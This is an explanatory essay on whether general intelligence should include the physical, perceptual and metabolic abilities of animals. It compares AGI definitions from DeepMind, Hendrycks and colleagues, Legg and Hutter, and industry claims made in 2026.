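# Does General Intelligence Include the Physical and Metabolic Abilities of Animals?

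## The question and the competences at issue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad ability, and most people who use the term judge that breadth by comparison with humans. Most of them agree that it includes language and reasoning, but they disagree about whether it includes seeing, moving and staying alive, which take up an animal's day and much of a person's. The answer determines whether a system that can write software and prove theorems but cannot clear a table is generally intelligent or only partly so.

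Three animals illustrate the kinds of ability in dispute. A peregrine falcon climbs above its prey and dives at more than 300 kilometres an hour, adjusting its wings and tail as the prey turns. A bat hunts in the dark by calling and listening for the echo. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so if the echo from a moth returns after 10 milliseconds, the sound has travelled 3.4 metres out and back, and the moth is 1.7 metres away. A cow lives on grass, but its own enzymes cannot break down the cellulose. Microbes in the rumen, the largest chamber of its stomach, ferment the cellulose into fatty acids, which the cow absorbs.

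Is an AI system less generally intelligent if it can do none of this? Humans are the usual example of general intelligence, yet nobody dives like a falcon or lives on grass, and the blind people who have taught themselves to find objects by clicking their tongues get a much coarser picture than a bat does. Lacking one species' speciality therefore cannot by itself count against a system.

It would also be too quick to answer no, because people share general kinds of ability with other animals even when they lack particular feats. They lack the falcon's dive, the bat's sonar and the ability to digest grass, but they can run, catch a ball, thread a needle, see and digest bread. A language model in a data centre lacks whole kinds of ability, because it has no limbs of its own and does nothing to feed or repair itself. The dispute is about whether general intelligence includes these wider kinds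 of ability.

### Three kinds of competence

Perceptual competence is the ability to extract usable information from the senses, as a bat does from an echo or a dog from a scent trail. Physical competence is the ability to move and act on the world through a body, as in balancing, grasping or flying. Metabolic competence is the ability to obtain and convert energy and to regulate, repair and maintain one's own body. Examples include a cow's digestion, healing a cut and holding a steady temperature.

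Animals rarely use one of these competences alone. The falcon has to track its prey while it steers, and its last meal supplies the energy for the dive. An AI system, though, can have one of the three without the others. A model that interprets photographs has some perceptual competence but no physical competence. Connecting it to a robot gives it some, though how much depends on what the robot's own controller already does. AI systems are furthest from metabolic competence. One of the closer approaches is UBTECH's factory humanoid, the Walker S2. Scientific American has reported that it can swap its own battery, but the robot does not generate the electricity or grow a new arm.

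The word "cognitive" does not neatly separate these kinds of ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. These include perception and "generation", the production of outputs, including speech, text and motor movements. None of the ten concerns energy or self-repair.

### What kind of thing general intelligence is

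Nobody can look at a falcon's wing and doubt that it exists. Intelligence is different. It is a construct, a property that researchers infer from patterns in behaviour or test scores because they cannot observe it directly. People who do well on one set of mental problems tend to do well on others, for example, and many psychologists infer a common factor from that pattern. Others read the same scores as a snapshot of what a culture happens to teach. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan takes this second view in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

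Whether a cow's digestion is part of its intelligence depends on what the construct of intelligence is for, so examining the rumen cannot settle the question. Some answers are still better than others. A construct is useful if the abilities grouped under it correlate, or if scores on some of them predict performance on the rest. It must also be possible to measure the construct separately from other things. Burnell and colleagues warn that a test which fails to isolate its target faculty may give a misleading picture of a system's general capabilities. For example, a robot may drop a cup because it planned badly or because its gripper is worn.

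Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The falcon's dive is a very strong but very narrow ability. Giving an AI system the same ability would add one task to those it can do, and would make it much more general only if the skill carried over to other tasks.

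Some abilities might carry over in that way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that language does, because predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model which masters it can handle an open-ended range of requests. By that reasoning, the first capable language models were already AGI, and they didn't need a body. Musser adds that human minds do not work this way, since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, natural or artificial. Gopnik told Scientific American that abilities can conflict, and that young children plan badly for the same reason that they learn fast and flexibly. If Gopnik is right, deciding what belongs to general intelligence is partly a choice about how to use the phrase.

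### Component, precondition, product, or none of these

An ability can relate to general intelligence in four ways, and much of the argument about bodies comes from running them together.

A competence can be a component of general intelligence. One of the safest examples is the ability to draw a valid conclusion from unfamiliar premises. A system that lacked this ability would be less intelligent for that reason alone.

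A physical or metabolic ability can be a precondition for general intelligence, something it needs in order to exist or work. For example, a person loses consciousness within seconds if blood stops reaching the brain, but intelligence tests don't measure circulation.

An intelligent system can achieve the results of some animals' physical abilities by other means. Humans have no wings, but they worked out how to build aircraft, some of which fly faster than any falcon.

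Or it can be unrelated. Some people can roll their tongues into a tube and some cannot, and nothing about their intelligence follows.

An animal's ability can be described by its mechanism or by its result. A cow's ability, for example, can be described as fermenting cellulose in a rumen, which humans cannot do, or as getting food out of grassland, which humans have done for thousands of years by keeping cows. Under the second description, humans have the ability because of their intelligence. Nearly every animal skill can be described in both ways, so anyone who claims that humans "can" or "cannot" do what an animal does needs to specify which description they mean.

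The preconditions for intelligence depend on the system. A brain needs blood, while a computer needs electricity and cooling. Preconditions can also depend on the stage of life. An infant might need to handle objects to learn how they behave, but an adult who became paralysed would keep that knowledge. In that case, movement would be a precondition for acquiring intelligence but not for having it.

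It can be unclear which parts of an AI product count as the system. If a language model flies a drone, the ability to fly might belong to the model, to the drone's autopilot or to the two together. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They acknowledge that this has an awkward result, which they compare to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

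Distinguishing the four relations shows that some familiar arguments prove less than they seem to. An organism must stay alive to think, which makes survival a precondition of thinking but doesn't settle whether it is part of thinking. Similarly, a clever enough AI could design its own robot, which makes physical skill a possible product of intelligence but doesn't show that an AI without the robot already has everything that general intelligence includes.

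### Where the term came from

Neither of the two early wordings settles the question. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a passage that Burnell and colleagues quote from his paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. He compares these systems with the brain, not the rest of the body. But some operations are physical, and a system that was no use on a factory floor would fail the last condition wherever the work there called for human judgement. Under Gubrud's wording, then, a system must be useful in physical settings but doesn't need hands.

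Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase, "artificial general intelligence", in 2001 as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book in 2007. It described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve complex problems "in a variety of contexts" and can also learn to deal with problems unknown to them when they were built. This description doesn't mention humans, brains or bodies, and a context could be a forest or a spreadsheet. It emphasizes learning to handle problems the system was not built for, which is where the falcon's dive, however fast, looks weakest as a candidate for general intelligence.

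Earlier descriptions of generally capable machines included more physical abilities. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, tell jokes, grease a car and have a fight. The later "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical abilities when it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. She said the term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

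### Moravec's paradox

The struggle Mitchell describes is known as Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers did complex arithmetic and played board games competently long before a robot could reliably turn a doorknob or fold a shirt. He argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but on abstract reasoning for only a tiny fraction of that time, so the older skills feel effortless even though they require an enormous amount of unconscious processing.

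This observation is a valuable correction to human vanity, and it gives a reason to take perception and movement seriously, because how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. But the difficulty engineers had with a task does not show whether the ability is a component, a precondition or a product of intelligence. A machine that lived on grass would also be hard to build, and that would not show that digestion is part of intelligence. Early failure at a task does not justify leaving it out of the definition either. If Mitchell's history is right, researchers dropped the physical world from AGI largely for convenience, because progress there was slow.

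Which tasks are hard or easy for machines also changes over time. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a set of household challenges for humanoid robots, including opening a door with a round knob and frying an egg. Holson thought home robots were about 15 years away. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat the tests within months. A definition of general intelligence that excluded manipulation because machines were bad at it would need rewriting as machines improved.

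### The claims of September 2026

The question became pressing when prominent people announced that AGI had arrived. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge for themselves. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was vaguer about when AGI arrived, saying it might have been with the previous model, Astra, or the next one.

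Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without hedging, that "AGI has arrived". Huang had a financial interest in the matter, since Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two earlier such announcements, and in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company.

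AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which assessed Astra against the tests researchers have proposed, found no particular definition of AGI in either man's statement, although The Next Web reported that Brockman was using OpenAI's own, systems generally smarter than humans. Brockman stressed that Astra could use a computer to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. This is strong evidence of AGI in the sense Mitchell says the term acquired, the ability to do a person's work at a connected computer, but hardly evidence of AGI under a definition that includes the coffee test.

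Several of the critics who answered in September also left bodies aside. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that an eight-year-old must be able to do some trivial things that Astra cannot, and doubted that it matched all human cognitive capabilities. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that there was no "sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" for judging the claim. The AI critic Gary Marcus had drawn up ten tests with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Roytburg's examples from the list, none of which requires a robot, are writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

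Others raised the physical objection, mostly earlier in the year. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long held up the house cat as a standard that machines fail to meet, said at the RAISE Summit that language models pass the bar exam but are useless with real signals such as video from industrial sensors. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said this is why nobody yet has a domestic robot, or a car that drives itself anywhere without human help. In April, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported that robots fail at 88% of household tasks, citing Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

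How strongly an 88 percent failure rate counts against Brockman and Huang depends on how one thinks physical competence relates to general intelligence. If it is a component of general intelligence, the failures are direct evidence that AGI has not arrived. If it is a product of general intelligence, the failures are weaker evidence, because a capable mind can lack good hands or the time to learn to use them. They would still be some evidence, since one would expect a generally intelligent system to make progress with whatever body it was given.

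## Definitions that use human abilities or human work as the standard

Most definitions of AGI use people as the standard. Some compare a system with a person's mental abilities, which a psychologist might test at a desk. Others compare it with the jobs and chores that people do, many of which can't be done at a desk. The choice of comparison largely determines how many of the body's abilities a definition includes.

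### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets one of the most detailed mental standards. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. The paper defines AGI as an AI system that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is the range of things the adult can do, and proficiency is how well the adult does them. The standard is one adult, not the combined expertise of all well-educated adults, so a system need not know both neurosurgery and patent law.

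The authors split cognition into ten domains and give each 10% of the total score. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI. Within each domain, the authors adapt tests that psychologists use on people. Some questions concern physical action but don't require any. For example, in one visual item the test-taker works out which path a zip must follow to close a suitcase.

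OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but only 4 of the 10 points for visual processing, and neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories. These scores are now out of date. The framework's website, which Hendrycks and colleagues maintain, still listed only these two in August 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next month. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the framework is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, though the authors accept that graders may disagree.

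### Minds, actuators and sensors

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure what a mind can do, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Their reason has some merit, since a robot can have a weak grip, or a person poor eyesight, without being stupid.

But several of their tests seem to break the rule. They give one point for reacting quickly to a single signal and another for reacting correctly to one of several. Moving a pointer is worth one point, and a sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. The system's voice quality is worth three points, and includes whether it can hold a conversation without long delays. Rhythm is worth one point and can involve playing or humming along to a beat. These tests make up seven of the 100 points. GPT-5 earned two of the seven, both for its voice.

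A person needs muscles for nearly all of this. An AI system doesn't, but its reaction time depends partly on its chips and internet connection, which are hardly mental abilities. In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed but do not make it one of their ten faculties, because it depends on hardware and network speed as well as on thinking.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that these tests measure control rather than equipment, since a virtual mouse has no motor to wear out and a synthetic voice has no larynx. This distinction is coherent, but it also makes motor skill count toward general intelligence. Two people with equally healthy hands can play the same piano very differently, and the difference is mostly one of control. An examiner could hold the equipment constant for AI systems too, by having every model operate the same robot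 arm, real or simulated.

Finding the right key in a coat pocket by touch also takes interpretation, just as recognising a face in a photograph does. Hendrycks and colleagues test the interpretation of images without grading the quality of the camera. Their reason therefore justifies leaving out grip strength and fingertip sensitivity, but not skill in using a hand. It would also exclude the shape of the falcon's wings and the sharpness of its eyes, but not its ability to steer.

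### What the underlying theory includes

Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they describe as the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. It is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Cattell and Horn distinguished fluid reasoning, used for unfamiliar problems, from crystallized knowledge, gained through education and experience. Horn later added more abilities. Carroll brought together a large body of research that used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together, and arranged the results in three tiers. The top tier is a single general factor, g. The second contains broad abilities such as visual processing, and the third contains more than 80 narrow ones, such as remembering which items belong together.

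The full list of broad abilities includes a good deal of the body:

- psychomotor ability, which is moving the fingers, hands and limbs with precision, coordination or strength
- psychomotor speed, which is how quickly and fluently a person makes such movements
- kinesthetic ability, which is sensing the position and movement of one's own body
- tactile ability, which is getting information from touch
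- olfactory ability, which is getting information from smell.

The adaptation to AI includes nothing on this list except the single point for moving a pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge leaving out "kinesthetic abilities", but they attribute these to a rival account, Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. This could easily mislead a reader into thinking that only Gardner's followers count bodily skill. Gardner meant skill in using the body, which is close to what CHC theory calls psychomotor ability. McGrew, one of the 33 authors, helped write the 2018 version of CHC theory, which includes that ability.

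Psychologists often leave these abilities out too. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a meta-analysis of standardized tests, counts 17 broad abilities in CHC theory but examines only nine. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives a typical list of eight, none of which involves movement, touch or smell. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, an article about ageing and federal judges, describes touch as one of three broad abilities that remain unconfirmed. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to use the tests that psychologists give to people, which may explain why their definition has the same gaps.

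Hendrycks and colleagues could have given a better reason for leaving out movement than the one about actuators. According to *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, a study of aircraft-tracking tests in military selection, many lines of research suggest that psychomotor skills are largely independent of cognitive ones. If so, a person's score for hand steadiness reveals little about how well they reason, and adding the two scores together makes the total harder to interpret.

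The argument from movement's independence of general ability is strongest if a single general ability exists, and the founders of CHC theory disagreed about whether one does. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* recounts that Horn regarded g as a statistical abstraction, not a real mechanism in the brain. Carroll thought g might have a biological basis but conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact". If Horn was right, general intelligence is a list of abilities, and someone has to choose which ones to include. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten equally weighted domains and acknowledge that other choices would be reasonable.

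### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's earlier framework, Levels of AGI, is less detailed but more explicit about bodies. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, classify AI systems by performance and generality. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The framework compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would leave out people who cannot read. A general system must reach its level on most cognitive tasks, but not necessarily all.

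One of the paper's six principles is that AGI concerns cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The paper adds that physical ability "increases a system's generality" but is not a prerequisite for AGI. However, the table doesn't count physical ability, because it defines a general system as one that can do a "wide range of non-physical tasks". A robot that learned to cook, weld and dress wounds would become more general under the principle without changing its place in the table.

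The column for narrow systems has no such restriction. A drone that hunted like a falcon, and better than any human pilot could, would fit under "Superhuman Narrow AI". Physical skills can therefore qualify a machine as a narrow system, but they don't count toward generality, however many it has.

Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks for mostly practical reasons. They note that most definitions already focused on other tasks and that robots seemed to be lagging behind. These reasons fit Melanie Mitchell's account of how physical abilities dropped out of the idea of AGI, and they explain the choice better than they justify it. Morris and colleagues also accept that a system might need a body to acquire some of its knowledge of the world. A body would then be necessary for some routes to AGI without being part of what AGI means.

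They review a definition by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote of AI that can learn to perform "as broad a range of tasks as a human". This wording allows physical tasks but doesn't require them, because one range can be as broad as another without including the same tasks. A system with no body couldn't cook or carry things, but it might make up for that with tasks no person can do, such as working in a hundred languages.

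### The 2026 framework and a system without a body

DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, does include movement. It lists motor control under generation, along with computer control and tool use. Generation here means how well a system carries out an action, as distinct from how well it decides what to do. For example, a waiter who picks the right route through a crowded room but drops the tray has failed at generation, not at planning.

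They are more hesitant about touch, smell and the perception of temperature. They write that these senses could help a system that cooks or works in a factory, but that it is unclear how much they matter for intelligent behaviour, so the framework mentions them without dividing them into abilities. The same reasoning would apply to hearing. Deaf people are no less intelligent for being unable to hear, yet the framework divides hearing into 11 abilities, from judging loudness to following a conversation. The real explanation may be that today's AI systems commonly handle sound and rarely handle smell.

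| Ability in CHC theory | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Psychomotor ability and speed | Only moving a pointer | Motor control, under generation |
| Reaction and decision speed | Included | Measured separately from the ten faculties |
| Kinesthetic ability | Left out | Not listed |
| Tactile ability | Left out | Mentioned but not broken down |
| Olfactory ability | Left out | Mentioned but not broken down |

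Burnell and colleagues would compare a system's score on each faculty with the scores of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They treat a score below the sample's median on any faculty as a significant weakness. If a system has no body but does very well at everything else, whether it has a significant weakness depends on its score for the faculty of generation.

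A weakness in motor control will not show up if nobody tests for it, which is likely for now. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The competition covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where the researchers saw the largest gaps, so it sought no new tests of perception or movement.

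If motor control is tested, the result depends on how the scores within the faculty are combined, which Burnell and colleagues leave open. For example, a system might take five tests of generation, covering writing, speech, computer control, tool use and motor control, each scaled so that the median adult gets 50. If it got 90 on the first four and 0 on motor control, its average would be 72, well above the typical adult's. If the lowest score were used instead, the system would get 0 and rank below almost everyone in the sample.

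Burnell and colleagues also mention item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate an underlying ability from the pattern of someone's successes and failures. Few people speak fluently but cannot move at all, so a model fitted to human answers would have little data for estimating the ability of a system with that profile. The estimate matters because they hold that a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A system without a body could match it under one rule for combining scores but not under the other.

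Connecting the system to a robot raises a further problem. Burnell and colleagues would test the system together with its built-in tools, so they would give the human volunteers the same tools. It is easy to give volunteers a calculator, but harder to see what it would mean to give them the controller that keeps a robot upright, since healthy adults already have something similar in their own nervous systems.

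Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about tools. They regard web search, for example, as a workaround that can hide a poor memory. By the same logic, a ready-made walking controller would hide a model's inability to walk. A language model that tells a robot with such a controller where to go would get much more credit for movement under DeepMind's approach than under theirs.

### Paid work

Standards based on work seem more likely to include the body, because people pay for roofing and nursing as well as for accountancy. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This wording doesn't exclude physical work, but because it says "most", a system without a body could meet the definition if people can do more than half of all valuable work at a screen. That share depends on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages,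 which the definition doesn't specify.

Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since a company can stop building robots because the research is slow or expensive without changing its mind about what AGI should eventually do.

The definition has also lost some of its practical importance. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once had a provision that the arrival of AGI would trigger, but that a fixed term has replaced it. When a reporter asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether his remark about the "AGI era" was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer had anything to do with that agreement and was now more of a mission-level or even spiritual concept.

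The two companies had reportedly considered a much cruder standard, $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow products such as the iPhone earn billions without being generally intelligent. The world's dairy cows are another example, since together they earn their owners a great deal of money.

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of ordinary paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A bricklayer's job counts as much as a lawyer's, so a system without a body gets credit only for desk jobs. The result also depends on the economy. In 1800, when most people worked on the land, the same system would have qualified for very few jobs, even though it would have been just as intelligent as it is today.

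A system might also get physical work done by paying people to do it. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The AI could, for example, rent a workshop and hire people to make furniture. Such physical results would be a product of its intelligence, much as the milk we get by grazing cows on grassland is a product of ours.

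Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical tasks from AGI but include them in a separate category, "Replacement AI", which they define as AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour loses its economic value. This standard is more demanding than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people only at "most" work and doesn't mention cost. Using two categories also separates how intelligent a system is from how much of the economy it could take over, which the charter treats together. Under these definitions, a system that could not lay bricks might still count as AGI, even though it could not replace bricklayers.

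### The coffee test

Wozniak's coffee test requires a body, since the machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home. But much of the difficulty is cognitive. The machine has to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee maker it has never seen, guess which cupboard holds the filters and notice that the water tank is empty. It then has to pour without spilling.

Suppose a language model received video from a visitor's glasses and gave instructions through an earpiece, and the visitor made good coffee by following them. The model would have supplied nearly all the common sense that the test requires but none of the movement, so it would fail the test as Wozniak set it. Whether that seems fair depends on whether one thinks the test measures physical skill or the ability to cope with an unfamiliar place.

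In 2022 Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for judging AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues observe that this task needs a robot, while his others, such as understanding a novel or writing a long program without bugs, do not. Three years later Marcus co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which a system could score 100% without being able to cook. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since a co-author need not agree with every line of a paper, but they show that even people who have thought about AGI for years have not settled what role the body should play in defining it.

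### Physical AGI

In *Physical AI* (October 2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory defines "Physical AGI" as an artificial system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world. It must be able to solve unfamiliar real problems in many domains about as well as capable humans do. This definition requires physical competence, so reasoning that never leads to successful action is not enough.

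The authors describe such a system along four dimensions. Breadth is the range of physical conditions it can handle. They warn against measuring this by counting tasks, because many tasks with different names use the same grasp, while a small change in friction can require quite different control. Depth is how accurately and reliably it performs. Plasticity is how little time, computing power, risk and human help it needs to acquire a new ability. Continuity is whether it keeps what it has learned and can use it later.

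They also distinguish three outcomes when a robot meets something new. It may succeed with abilities it already has, for example by planning a different way to reach into a narrow container. It may work out a solution and then lose it. Or it may keep the solution and be able to do something it could not do before, without forgetting older skills. Only the last outcome extends the robot's abilities, and they insist that a tester cannot recognise it from a single success, since the robot may already be familiar with a task that is new to the tester.

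One of their examples is a drawer that will not open. It may be locked or jammed, or the robot may have a poor grip on the handle, and each problem calls for a different response. The robot cannot tell which problem it has just from the drawer not moving, so it may have to pull gently and see what happens. This example supports including physical competence better than the coffee test does, because acting is part of how the robot finds out what is wrong. The authors therefore hold that attaching a large model to a robot is not enough for Physical AGI, because the model has to be continually revised using feedback from the world.

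A falcon would do well on depth, and its range of prey and weather gives it some breadth, but it could not learn to repair the drawer. Under this standard, as under Goertzel and Pennachin's early description of AGI, one exceptional physical skill counts for little.

### The absence of metabolism

None of these standards, whether based on minds, jobs or robots, counts digesting food, healing or keeping warm. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why they leave out motor skills and touch, and Burnell and colleagues explain why they say little about smell, but neither group gives a reason for leaving out metabolism. The nearest thing to a reason is a general rule in both DeepMind frameworks that a system should be judged by what it can do, not how it does it. That rule would exclude fermenting grass in a rumen, which is a mechanism, but not keeping oneself supplied with energy, which is a result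 that a tester could measure.

CHC theory has no metabolic factor because of the method used to develop it. Factor analysis relies on differences between people, so a test that everyone passes cannot correlate with anything. Everyone who takes an intelligence test can presumably meet their basic metabolic needs, so testing for that would show no differences. People do differ in how well they regulate their blood sugar or recover from an injury, but intelligence tests don't measure those abilities, so the analysis could not have detected them. The absence of a metabolic factor is therefore not evidence that metabolism is unrelated to intelligence.

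Employers do not usually pay people for bodily functions such as digestion, either. Plasma donors are paid for something their bodies make, but nobody seems to have such work in mind when defining AGI. In standards based on work, upkeep is a cost. A Replacement AI has to be cheaper than a human worker, so its electricity and repairs count against it. Another system that did the same work on half the power would be better value without being more intelligent.

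Even *Physical AI* does not score a robot on obtaining energy, though it lists remaining battery charge among the things to consider when sharing out tasks. Its term "continuity" refers only to retained skill, not to self-maintenance. The paper does describe possible robots that notice the limits of their own bodies and propose new sensors or parts, which is closer to growth than anything in the other standards. But its test for such changes is whether the robot became more capable, and it states that continued operation is not in itself evidence of development.

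Hendrycks and colleagues come closest in this section to discussing metabolic competence. In a list of related concepts at the end of their paper, they define "Self-Sustaining AI" as AI that can run on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They list it separately from AGI and allow that it could arrive before or after AGI. An AGI could therefore depend on people for all its power and spare parts, and a system could sustain itself indefinitely without being generally intelligent. A herd of wild cattle finds its own food, fights off wolves and replaces its dead, so it already does most of what the definition of Self-Sustaining AI requires, but these abilities would earn it no points towards AGI.

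## Definitions that apply to any agent

Tests designed for well-educated adults and measures based on paid work cannot be applied to animals. Some researchers have therefore tried to define intelligence without reference to people, in a way that applies to any agent, meaning anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a cow, a chess program or a robot. Under these definitions, physical competence can count toward intelligence, and sometimes metabolic competence can too, but how much they count depends on where one thinks the agent ends and which tasks one thinks it should face.

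### Universal intelligence

The best-known definition that applies to any agent comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals in many different environments. They then turned this idea into a formula.

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. The player is the agent, the guess is the action and the way the coins land is the observation. The reward is the coins, which the player keeps after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, but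 if they are heavily biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

Legg and Hutter use numerical rewards to give an agent its goal, much as dog trainers use treats because they can't explain a goal to a dog. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs between environments. The total reward can never exceed 1 in any environment. An agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there.

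Because intelligence is supposed to be broad, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's values across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Each one's weight depends on its complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight is 2^(−K), which means that every extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

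Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ stands for an environment and Σ means adding up over all of them.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that expect the simpler pattern do better on average when simple environments are given more weight.

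By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had very little intelligence. It did extremely well in one fairly complex environment but would have failed in almost all others, including chess with slightly different rules. A falcon is less narrow, but its dive would add little to its score because diving helps in so few environments.

### Where the body falls

Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for a body. They don't specify the agent's senses or limbs, because the agent and its environment exchange only symbols. Anyone who applies the formula to an animal therefore has to decide which parts of the animal belong to the agent and which belong to the environment.

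Suppose the agent is the falcon's brain. Its actions are the nerve signals it sends out, its observations are the signals that come back, and everything else, including the falcon's wings, is environment. The shape and strength of the wings then add nothing to the agent's intelligence, but steering counts toward it, because the brain's outputs control the wings and better outputs catch more prey. Hendrycks and colleagues needed a distinction like this between control and equipment, and here it follows from where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn.

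An agent also doesn't need a body to get credit for physical competence, because the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including a falcon's body in simulated air and a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. Every agent faces all of these environments. A language model would get some credit for flight if it could learn to fly the simulated falcon, and a real falcon's brain would also be tested on chess.

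A cow's brain controls grazing and chewing and influences the muscles of the gut, so these count as its behaviour. But it does not control how the microbes in the rumen break down cellulose. Legg and Hutter point out that an environment can be very complex and still be easy, if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Fermentation is rather like this for a cow's brain. The chemistry is very complicated, but the brain has little to do with it once the grass is in the rumen, so successful fermentation is hardly evidence of the brain's intelligence.

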